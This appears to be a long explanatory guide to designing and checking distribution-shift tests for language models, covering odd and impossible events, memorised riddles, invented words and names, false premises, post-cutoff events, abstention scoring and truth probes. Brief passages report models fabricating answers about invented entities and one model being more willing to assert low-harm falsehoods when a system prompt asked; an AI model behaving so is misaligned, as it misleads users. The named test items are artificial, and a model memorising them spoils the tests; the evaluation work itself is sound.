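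Questions about how an event would unfold become unanswerable sooner than questions that can be answered from grammar alone. The answer to "Will a cake baked inside a freezer rise?" is no, but "Will a cake baked inside a sigh rise?" has no answer. "What did she bake inside the sigh?" can still be answered with "a cake", because that requires only the grammar. The tester should therefore note whether each item's answer comes from grammar, general knowledge or working out how the event would unfold.

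### Uncommon topics

A new topic is different from a new domain, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts* (Waldis and Gurevych, 2023) classifies a move from arguments about solar energy to arguments about health care as a topic shift, and a move from social media to a debating platform as a domain shift. Changing the topic usually alters fewer other properties of the text. In the paper's four tasks with only a topic shift, average text length changed by about two words at most. In the three with only a domain shift, it changed by 31 to 61 words, so length could explain part of any fall in accuracy.

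*Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim et al., 2025) changed the setting of 1,198 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark while keeping the numbers and the logic. GPT-4o marked the names, foods, places and other cultural details in each problem. The researchers then compiled replacements by hand for six countries, including Pakistan, Somalia and Suriname. A mapping rule for each problem ensured that a repeated name got the same replacement each time. Across 14 models, accuracy fell by between 0.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 5.9% (Llama 3.1 8B).

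These drops are small, and unfamiliar culture may not explain all of them. Karim and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may handle the new names less efficiently, which would add a token-level shift. Some replacements also make the problem itself odd. In one, two people sell boxes of "Sai bhaji", a spinach and lentil stew, instead of boxes of chocolate bars, and the model has to say how many are in a box. That problem would puzzle a reader from Pakistan too.

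A larger risk is that a new topic requires new knowledge. In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) wrote pairs of science problems with the same logical structure in different fields. Of the 69 gains from switching on step-by-step reasoning, 63 depended on the knowledge a problem required and not on the shared structure. Two problems with identical logic can therefore be quite different tests. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that on French trivia topics that models knew poorly, their accuracy stayed near chance even for beginners' questions, while people's accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert questions. A tester who saw only the models' scores might conclude that an unusual topic confuses them, when they lack the facts. The moss item avoids this problem because answering it requires no knowledge of moss.

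### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

Philosophers and psychologists sort events into modal categories according to whether they could happen. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases about everyday actions and gave each one four endings. For example, someone bakes a cake inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). An impossible event breaks a law of nature but could happen in a story with different laws. An inconceivable event makes no sense in any world, because a sigh, for instance, is not the kind of thing that can contain a cake.

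They asked 149 people to sort the phrases into the four categories and 50 people to rate each event's likelihood from 0 to 100.

| Category | Judgements that matched the researchers' label | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People judged the improbable events to be probable 36% of the time, which is understandable, since many cooks do bake cakes in air fryers. When sorting events, people could usually tell impossible ones from inconceivable ones (the bottom two rows), but they rated both almost equally likely. A tester who used only a likelihood scale would miss this difference, so raters should also sort the items.

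Hu and colleagues then measured the surprisal of each ending, averaged over its tokens, in five neural language models from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama 3 (70 billion). In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Word frequency cannot explain the last increase, because the inconceivable endings were more common in the Dolma corpus than the others. A baseline that predicts words from counts of word sequences in Dolma did not reliably separate the four categories. The correlation between surprisal and people's likelihood ratings had a magnitude of 0.60 to 0.68 for the neural models and 0.22 for the baseline.

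These averages hide a lot of overlap between individual sentences. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found a clearer signal in the models' activations. They took pairs of sentences such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice" and the same sentence with "fire", recorded the activations r at the final full stop, and averaged the differences:

v = mean of ( r(probable) − r(impossible) )

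To classify a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's activations with v. The sentence with the higher result should be the probable one. They built a separate v for each pair of categories. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction in their three other data sets. It worked less well in smaller models.

They also used these scores to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B.

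| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The researchers chose these examples, but predictions from activations also fitted people's answers better overall. Sentence probability hardly distinguishes a clean car from a clean cloud, so it is a poor way to assign single items to levels. Both studies found that models learn to separate inconceivable events from impossible ones before they learn to separate impossible events from improbable ones. A weak model is therefore most likely to miss the difference between the roller coaster and Sun examples.

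Noticing that an event is odd doesn't determine what a model does next. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied what small models predict after a surprising word, as in "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate…". A simple formula approximated the predictions well:

p(next word) ∝ p(next word | earlier words)^a × p(next word | last word)^b

The models favoured words that fitted both the surprising word and the sentence before it. This is mild evidence that a strange word doesn't make a model's predictions incoherent, though the English models were trained on only 20,000 sentences. None of these three studies followed the strange event with an ordinary question, so they don't show whether the Surat items would lower accuracy.

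### Familiar patterns in unfamiliar places

Some sentence patterns are typical of particular subjects, as "Take one…, stir in…" is of recipes. A model might use the pattern to guess what a prompt is about, and then guess incorrectly when the pattern appears in a prompt about something else. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by treating a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb.

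They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples that link pairs such as Paris and France, using one sentence pattern for each kind of relation. They then tested five versions of each pattern, both on its own relation (in-domain) and on relations from other subjects (cross-domain). The Paris questions in the table illustrate the five versions, and the figures are for the instruction-tuned models.

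| Condition | Illustration | 1B: in-domain, cross-domain | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 93%, 42% | 92%, 51% | 94%, 40% |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91%, 40% | 91%, 43% | 93%, 42% |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 90%, 41% | 90%, 49% | 93%, 56% |
| Disfluent (random words, same parts of speech) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 24%, 25% | 22%, 27% | 13%, 24% |
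| Paraphrase (new pattern, same meaning) | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53%, 44% | 75%, 63% | 84%, 50% |

For the antonym and disfluent versions, "accuracy" means giving the original answer, even though the altered question no longer has one. In-domain, antonyms barely changed accuracy, which is good evidence that the models had learned to respond to the pattern with little regard for what the words meant. But random words lowered accuracy sharply, so the paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is not typical of this experiment.

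The cross-domain drop is harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues wrote every training sentence as a vague association to avoid hinting at the subject. In one wording for countries, the first item "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. Paris is associated with France, but also with fashion and the Seine. The model could tell that the answer should be a country only from the sentence pattern, which it had learned in fine-tuning. When Paris appeared in the pattern for artistic genres, nothing in the prompt indicated a country, so another answer was not clearly a mistake.

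They also tested models that they had not fine-tuned. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets to sort by mood, accuracy with synonyms fell from 69% in-domain to 36% cross-domain for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a template counted as in-domain for a given tweet if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. Templates that failed in their original wording will tend to fail with synonyms too, so some gap is almost guaranteed. The samples also seem tiny, since Llama 4 Maverick's in-domain scores on this task (33%, 67%, 83% and 50%) are all multiples of one sixth.

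The five conditions are still useful, because different explanations predict different profiles:

- A model that understands the request does well on the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions in both domains, and rarely gives the original answer to the other two.

- A model that has memorised the pair (Paris, France) gives the original answer everywhere.

- A model that has memorised the prompt does well only on the exact version.

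- A model that relies on particular words does well in-domain on the exact and synonym versions only, and badly on everything cross-domain.

- A model that relies on the sentence pattern also gives the original answer to antonym and disfluent versions in-domain, and does much worse cross-domain.

The second profile is a serious concern for the Surat question. A model may output "India" whenever "Surat" appears, regardless of the rest of the prompt, and would then appear robust at every level. A few questions that need a different fact about Surat, such as which river it is on, would expose this.

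*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) keeps the form of familiar riddles but removes the trick. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday. The researchers altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ten times each. They also tested 100 people on six items each.

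| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Inventing a trick where there was none accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles. Memorisation is a likely cause. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. All the models ran without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much smaller drop than the others, so the average may not describe the strongest current systems.

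The altered riddles are ordinary problems in wording that usually goes with a different problem. A prompt very close to a famous text can therefore be harder than one that resembles no particular text, even though a search for the nearest match in the training data would rank it as highly familiar.

### Invented words

Replacing words with invented ones removes their meaning but keeps the grammar. Researchers call the result Jabberwocky text, after Lewis Carroll's poem. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all content words with random pronounceable strings, keeping the word order, the function words and endings such as "-ed". They asked chatbots to translate the text into normal English. On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything. But when a model saw it within a full paragraph of an unpublished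 story, altered in the same way, it translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

Some of the researchers' passages were too new to be in any training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a sports article on the day it appeared, with the numbers left in. The model recognised American football, probably from a phrase with the numbers 88 and 884, and correctly restored "receptions" and "yards". But it named the wrong teams and turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth". OpenAI's o3 received a new Reddit post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, and translated it as a question about the flavour enhancer MSG. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", the translation became a question about Dutch smoked beef, with nearly every other detail right.

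These examples show that models can recover the gist of a text from its structure, but not how often they do. The paper leaves a full account of the results for later. Its overall measure is the similarity between embeddings of the original and the translation, which is likely to be lenient. The two versions of the football article are about the same subject, so their embeddings could be close even though one reverses the other's judgement of the player.

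For a graded test, the prompt should settle on one meaning for the invented word, either through examples, as in the plonder item, or through a definition, as with the fnurzle. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of whole invented languages without sample sentences, so that following the rules meant producing unlikely text. They tested each rule 50 times on each of five models. Performance varied widely, but some outputs exactly matched the answer key for a complex translation, which a model could hardly achieve by repeating familiar word sequences.

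When the prompt defines what a name refers to, the choice of name may matter little. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), 18 models mostly lost only a few points on competition problems when the variables had uninformative or misleading names. Rewriting the content of the problems lowered scores more. For example, o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to control the strength of this shift by varying which words are replaced with invented ones. The program Wuggy matches each invented word to the length and letter patterns of the word it replaces. The mildest versions replace one noun, one verb or one adjective, and the strongest replaces all eligible content words. Two other versions drop the function words and shuffle either the real content words or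 the invented ones. Comparing the versions separates the effect of losing word meanings from that of losing sentence structure.

Invented words are also a token-level shift, because a tokenizer will usually split "plonder" into more pieces than "country". Splitting the real word into as many tokens as the invented one controls for this, as it does for typos.

### Grammatical sentences without a coherent meaning

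Swapping real words for other real words avoids most of the tokenization problem. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) does this to captions with a program that replaces each content word with a different word of the same grammatical type. A caption about a black dog running beneath a blue sky could become "A silver table jumps under a green sea". The types need to be detailed enough to preserve the grammar, so *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) swaps singular nouns only for singular nouns and past-tense verbs only for past-tense verbs. The control for the captions is the same text run through the program with no words swapped, which is equivalent to setting a typo rate to zero.

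Swapping words does not reliably produce nonsense. For *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) asked people to rate how much sense 200 sentences made, from 1 to 7. The sentences came from five data sets of implausible or meaningless text, but their average rating was about 3.9, close to the neutral midpoint. They then had two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, write a short context in which each sentence might make sense. With these contexts, the average rose to about 5.3 or 5.4. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 when Llama described lightning that made the figures in a painting appear to run. A few sentences, including "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall," still made little sense with either model's context.

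A grammatical sentence made of random words may still have a meaning. If a tester wants items for which the only right response is to say that the question makes no sense, they have to try to find a sensible reading of each one. Olsen and Padó's method suits this purpose. The tester asks a model for a context, shows it to people, and keeps the item only if they still rate it as nonsense.

### Checking the items

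Raters should score fluency and oddness separately. A good semantic item is clearly odder than its base item but just as fluent. If fluency falls too, the tester has changed the grammar as well as the meaning. Two raters per item are too few, because people disagree about oddness. In Olsen and Padó's study, the rank correlation between raters was only 0.164, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models cost less than human raters, but Phi and Llama both rated the sentences as much less sensible than people did. A tester could have a model sort a large pool of items and have people set the boundaries between levels.

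Confirming that the answer hasn't changed is a separate task. The safest method is to build the item from its logic. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) starts from formal premises and a query, applies rules that preserve logical equivalence, and pairs each result with a plain English version. The answer therefore stays the same, provided the English matches the logic. Even advanced models lost substantial accuracy on these variants.

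Most items have no formal version, so people have to check them. Automatically edited items need this check most. Two annotators reviewed 130 of Karim and colleagues' problems and judged that GPT-4o had marked every cultural detail correctly in only 73.8% and 79.2% of them, respectively. A missed name can make one person appear as two, so the researchers corrected the full set over several rounds. For the Surat items, showing several people the whole prompt and asking for the answer is enough. If anyone gives a thoughtful answer other than India, the item needs rewriting.

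### What a wrong answer might mean

Suppose a model reads about the clerk on the Sun and answers "None, because Surat would have burned up". It may have failed to understand the question, found a different but reasonable reading (for example, that "Surat" means the postcard), or treated the prompt as the start of a story in which ordinary geography no longer applies. Only the first is clearly a failure, but a right-or-wrong score does not distinguish between the three.

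Alternative readings are common enough to affect results. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept a single answer for each riddle, but found that some real riddles had valid literal solutions and some altered ones had valid inventive solutions. They therefore counted any logically sound answer as correct in their reported scores, and checked that the main finding also held under the single-answer rule. They also asked for a one-sentence explanation with every answer, to see what kind of reading the model had used. Such an explanation shows whether the answer is defensible, though it may not describe how the model reached it.

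The tester can check the fiction explanation by adding a sentence such as "Answer according to real-world geography" to both the base item and the shifted one. If this restores "India", the model had stored the answer and could use it, and the original prompt had left open which world the question was about. (Questions about well-known fictional worlds raise a different problem, because the story determines what is true.) If the model still answers wrongly, the tester can ask what the clerk is sorting and which city is on the card. Wrong answers suggest a comprehension failure. If the answers are right, the model followed the story but did not connect it to its stored information about Surat.

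The tester also needs an equally long story about a clerk in an ordinary post office. Karim and colleagues cite earlier work in which irrelevant sentences alone sharply lowered accuracy on GSM8K problems. If the post office story lowers accuracy as much as the Sun story does, the drop comes from the extra text, not its strange meaning.

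## Building factual shifts

A factual shift changes the underlying facts in a statement but not how the statement looks. The change can be as small as replacing Surat with Norminsk. Haller and colleagues did the reverse, changing how statements looked while keeping the facts fixed.

Unfamiliar claims are not the same as false ones, and a test can easily confuse the two. The table separates them.

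| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| True | Surat is in India. | Dharān is in Nepal. |
| False | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | Dharān is in Ecuador. |

The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is false (the capital is Canberra) but familiar, because many people believe it and the names "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together on the web. Dharān is a real city that far fewer pages mention. If a test set contains only familiar truths and unfamiliar falsehoods, a model can score well by rejecting every rare name. The tester therefore needs both true and false items at each level of familiarity, and corpus counts to confirm that the unfamiliar ones are rare.

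### The correct response for each type

| Type | Test item | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure true fact | In which country is the city of Dharān? | The fact: Nepal |
| Altered fact as a supposition | Suppose that Surat is in Peru. In which country is the city of Surat? | The prompt's version: Peru |
| Altered fact as a false premise | In which province of Pakistan is the city of Surat? | A correction: Surat is in India |
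| Well-known fiction | In the series *Family Guy*, in which country is the city of Quahog? | The story's version: the United States |
| Invented entity | In which country is the city of Norminsk? | Abstention |
| Event after the training cutoff | On what date did George Foreman die? (for a model whose training data ends in 2024) | Abstention |

For obscure facts, the scoring rule has to rank abstention above a wrong answer and below a right one. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention scores 0, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p > c/(1 + c). The model should therefore answer only when p is above 50% if c = 1, and only when p is above 75% if c = 3. The prompt should state the penalty, because the best policy depends on it.

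A net score can change little even when a model's behaviour changes a lot. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

The right response to an altered fact depends on the wording. If the prompt says "suppose", the model should follow the hypothetical. The question about Pakistan contains a mistake, which the model should correct. Strong models still fail on a good share of questions with false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives Claude Mythos Preview an honesty score of 80.0% on such questions, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The position of the false claim may also matter. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert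 low-harm falsehoods when a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) asked for them. The tester should therefore put the premise in the same part of the prompt every time.

An altered fact can also contradict other things the model has learned. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of moving the UK from Europe to Oceania, which makes it unclear who could win the 2028 European football championship. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on altered versions of facts whose two halves appear together in many Wikipedia articles, and the model then correctly answered only 17.9% of questions about related facts. The conflict may be milder when the altered fact appears only in the prompt, without fine-tuning, but it is still safest to ask only about the altered fact itself, not what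 follows from it.

A prompt about a fictional world needs to name the story. If it asks which country Quahog is in without mentioning *Family Guy*, "the United States" and "there is no such city" are both defensible answers.

### Inventing an entity

The simplest procedure swaps one name and keeps every other word. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds matched pairs this way. It replaces only proper nouns, not years or common nouns, and the replacement must be of the same type, so one festival replaces another.

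The names can come from a program or a language model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a generator that learns which letters tend to follow one another in real names, which is why "Norminsk" looks plausible. They then removed names that turned up in databases or web searches. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 terms and entities by recombining pieces of real names. They made terms by replacing half the words of a real one, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made entities by joining a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner". They kept a name only if it did not appear verbatim in Dolma in any of four capitalisation styles.

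They then asked models either whether the invented entity existed or about one of its properties, which assumes that it exists. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and those that did not were counted as hallucinations. The table gives hallucination rates for a sample of about 1,000 invented entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
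| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

GPT-OSS 20B almost always denied that an invented entity existed when asked directly, yet it usually gave a location when asked where the entity was. Mistaking invented names for real ones therefore cannot explain all of its fabrications. The existence questions may have made denial easier, though, since one asks whether the term "actually" exists. Larger models did not always hallucinate less. Within the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell up to 14 billion parameters and then rose sharply at 32 billion.

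Low rates can also come from excessive caution. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Every set of invented names therefore needs matched real names, ideally both common and rare. Rare names such as Dharān are the closer comparison, because they are nearly as unfamiliar but questions about them have answers. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare real ones and at 0.322 with abstention on common ones.

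Grading each response as either an abstention or an answer also misses some errors. Jung and Gonen found false claims about related subjects in 11 of the 64 abstentions they read. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding tasks that could not be done as described, some of which relied on plausible but nonexistent software features. It classed 66% of the hallucinations as confident fabrications. In others, the model said that something was wrong but went ahead anyway. These hedged responses made up 29% of hallucinations in the three models that hallucinated least, and 4% in the two oldest models. The tester should record hedged responses separately, because a user who reads the warning is better off than one who gets none.

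### Names that are not as new as they look

No search can prove that a name is unused. The version of Dolma that Jung and Gonen searched ends in 2023, so it cannot contain names coined later. A phrase can also be absent from a corpus and still have an obvious meaning. For example, *PhantomBench* includes "levamisole dermatitis" as a "non-existent" term, but levamisole is a real drug with known effects on the skin. A model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has read it sensibly, but the benchmark could count the answer as a hallucination.

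Names written by language models carry a different risk, because models tend to reuse names from their training data. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) used GPT-5.1 to invent experts, including "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", and checked them by hand and on Google Scholar. There may be no such professor, but Eleanor Vance is the heroine of Shirley Jackson's novel *The Haunting of Hill House*, and searching academic papers is a poor way to find names reused from fiction.

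Invented names can also be too similar to real ones. If a model replies "Do you mean Minsk?", that is a good response, and the grader should count it as an abstention. If it answers for Minsk without mentioning the change, the result reflects how the model reads names more than whether it fabricates. Leaving out names within one or two letters of a real one reduces such cases, and the copying check for token-level shifts can identify the rest.

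In a test of fabrication, using the model itself to filter candidate items would remove exactly the items that the model gets wrong. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used such a filter on a list of real, fictional and made-up entities. It dropped five of 156 candidates, four of them made-up, because Llama 3.3 70B could not classify them correctly. That is reasonable for a study of beliefs that researchers have planted in a model, which needs a clean baseline.

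### Events after the cutoff

Events that happened after a model's training data ended provide a more natural source of unfamiliar facts, but it is difficult to find out when the data ended. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week. A program extracted candidate questions from news reports, and people rejected those that a model could answer without having read the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then searched for dates at which the average score dropped, with no preset number of drops.

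| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Measured drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
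| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

A model's own statement about its cutoff is unreliable. The developer's date is better, but the model's knowledge can fade well before it. On Pęzik and colleagues' public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a declared cutoff of August 2025, averaged 1.50 for events in December 2024, 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March. Gemini 3 Pro fell more steeply, from 1.57 for November 2024 to 0.14 for January 2025, its declared cutoff. To avoid this transition period, the test should use only events after the model's release, which an open-weight model cannot have learned. The developer of a commercial model can update it without notice, so the tester should also measure these monthly scores again on the day of the test.

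The prompt encouraged refusals by telling the models to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Even so, Gemma 3 4B attempted 87% of the questions about events after its cutoff. A refusal also doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because developers may train it to decline questions about anything after its declared cutoff, even if it has learned about some later events.

Testers need to account for lucky guesses on post-cutoff items, as on any others. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of who won a tennis semi-final between two named players, which a model can get right half the time by chance. The Foreman question has a subtler problem because its wording includes the fact that he has died. A model whose data ends in 2024 may reply that he is still alive, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that a grading model may give credit for this. The reply was true when the training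 data ended, but it is not an abstention, so the tester should record it as an outdated answer.

When a prompt asks a model to reason as if it were at a stated earlier date, *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) counts any specific answer about a later event as wrong, even a correct one. This rule suits a test of whether a model can ignore what it knows. If the event instead falls after the model's real training cutoff, a correct answer more likely means that the tester has the wrong cutoff, that the event was predictable, or that the model looked it up, and the item needs replacing.

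Zheng, Shao and colleagues avoid the problem of uncertain cutoffs by using invented future events. Their ParallelEvents benchmark contains 41 sets of linked events from 2030 to 2035, such as a Typhoon Kael that strikes Japan and floods Okinawa. People had to correct about 35% of the generated entities to keep the events consistent. These items work for models with any present-day cutoff. But they are easier in one respect, because a model with a rough estimate of the current year can answer that 2032 has not happened yet, even if it has no estimate of its own cutoff.

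### Web search and published items

Neither kind of unknown item works as a test if the model can look things up. Jung and Gonen note that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often search the web before answering, and that finding nothing helps them abstain. On real but difficult questions, search can supply the answer. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%, but search did not lower the rate on legal cases (33.5% without, 35.6% with). To test what a model has learned, testers should use the developer interface with search off and report that setting.

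Publishing a test also makes it less useful. Norminsk now appears in public data sets and in papers that explain it is invented. A later model could recognise it as a test item and abstain for that reason, while still fabricating details about the next invented city. Tests based on real events go out of date faster, since each new model's training data includes some events that the previous model's data lacked. Publishing the generator and keeping the names private solves most of the problem, because anyone can then make a new list and check it against a current corpus. Jung and Gonen therefore present their pipeline as something to rerun, not just as a fixed list.

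### A third class besides true and false

Researchers have also looked for the difference between known and unknown claims inside models. The usual activation classifier has two classes, true and false, and must put "Norminsk is in Jamoates" (both names are invented) in one of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built one with a third class, "neither", for statements that the model has no grounds to accept or reject. It is called sAwMIL, short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning, and works as follows:

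1. It treats a statement as a bag of tokens, each with its own activations. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia", so most tokens carry no useful signal. A first linear classifier learns from whole bags which tokens do.

2. It labels the highest-scoring tokens in the final part of the statement ("Latvia") as positive and all others as negative, and trains a second linear classifier on the individual tokens.

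3. It repeats this for three questions: true or not, false or not, neither or not. If the three classifiers give a statement the scores g₁, g₂ and g₃, the probability of class k is

   p_k = exp(α_k g_k + β_k) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ gⱼ + βⱼ)

   where training sets each α and β.

4. A method called conformal prediction uses held-out examples to turn the scores into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Two labels in the set mean uncertainty, and an empty set means that the statement is unlike all three classes.

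On 16 open models, two-class classifiers often confidently labelled invented statements true or false, even when they were allowed to abstain. The three-class version was more accurate and transferred better to new subjects. The directions for true and false in the activations were not simple opposites, so "not true" and "false" are different signals.

The training examples for "neither" all contain invented names, so the classifier may have learned to detect odd names instead of missing knowledge. A true statement about Dharān would help to separate these explanations, provided the model's answers show no knowledge of where Dharān is. A classifier that detects missing knowledge should label this statement "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge the problem and suggest later events as more natural examples.

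### When the definition of "true" widens

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) builds on this classifier to test whether true statements still count as true after unfamiliar claims are added alongside them. The study covers sixteen open models from 2024, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and four types of statement in three domains. "Synthetic" statements contain invented names, and "Fictional" ones come from existing stories, games and invented languages.

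| Type | City Locations | Medical Indications | Word Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Surat is in India. | Pentobarbital treats insomnia. | A hoagy is an Italian sandwich. |
| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic. | Vancomycin does not treat lower respiratory infections. | A decalogue is an astronomer. |
| Synthetic | Norminsk is in Jamoates. | Alumil treats reticers. | A dostab is a scencer. |
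| Fictional | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. | The Trump Virus treats Xenovirus Takis-B. | A snozzberry is a berry. |

In the internal test, a baseline classifier learned to separate True statements from everything else. The researchers then moved the Synthetic statements into the "true" class, retrained the classifier and applied it to True statements it had not trained on. A retraction is a True statement that the baseline classifier classified as true but the retrained one did not. They repeated this with Fictional statements, with only the Fictional statements that are true in their story, and with random numbers resembling activations ("noise").

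In the behavioural test, they asked each model whether a True statement was true, false or neither, first on its own and then after 100 Synthetic or Fictional statements. A retraction is a change from "true" to "false" or "neither". The table gives retractions as a share of all True test statements, pooled over the sixteen models.

| Domain | What joins "true" | Internal | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
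| City Locations | Synthetic | 2.1% | 36.3% |
| | Fictional | 0.4% | 26.1% |
| | Fictional, true in the story | 0.4% | 24.5% |
| | Noise | 1.8% | – |
| Medical Indications | Synthetic | 4.5% | 27.1% |
| | Fictional | 0.6% | 24.6% |
| | Fictional, true in the story | 0.6% | 25.4% |
| | Noise | 0.9% | – |
| Word Definitions | Synthetic | 32.7% | 21.4% |
| | Fictional | 4.1% | 18.4% |
| | Fictional, true in the story | 1.2% | 18.6% |
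| | Noise | 2.6% | – |

Synthetic statements caused the most retractions in every domain and in both tests. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity determines how stable a model's judgements of truth are. They attribute this to models representing Synthetic statements much like real claims, while most represent fiction separately. If a model represents "Norminsk is in Jamoates" much like "Surat is in India", moving the boundary of what it treats as true to include the first is likely to affect its judgement of the second.

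The pattern is consistent, but several details weaken the conclusion. In the internal test on cities, noise caused almost as many retractions as invented cities did, so the small effect of invented cities may have little to do with familiarity. Each domain also had more Synthetic statements than Fictional ones (about 3,500 against 2,450 for word definitions), so the Synthetic condition changed more labels. And when the researchers repeated the internal test with a simpler classifier, Fictional statements caused the most retractions. They plausibly attribute this to that classifier's sensitivity to group averages, but the ranking still depends on the method.

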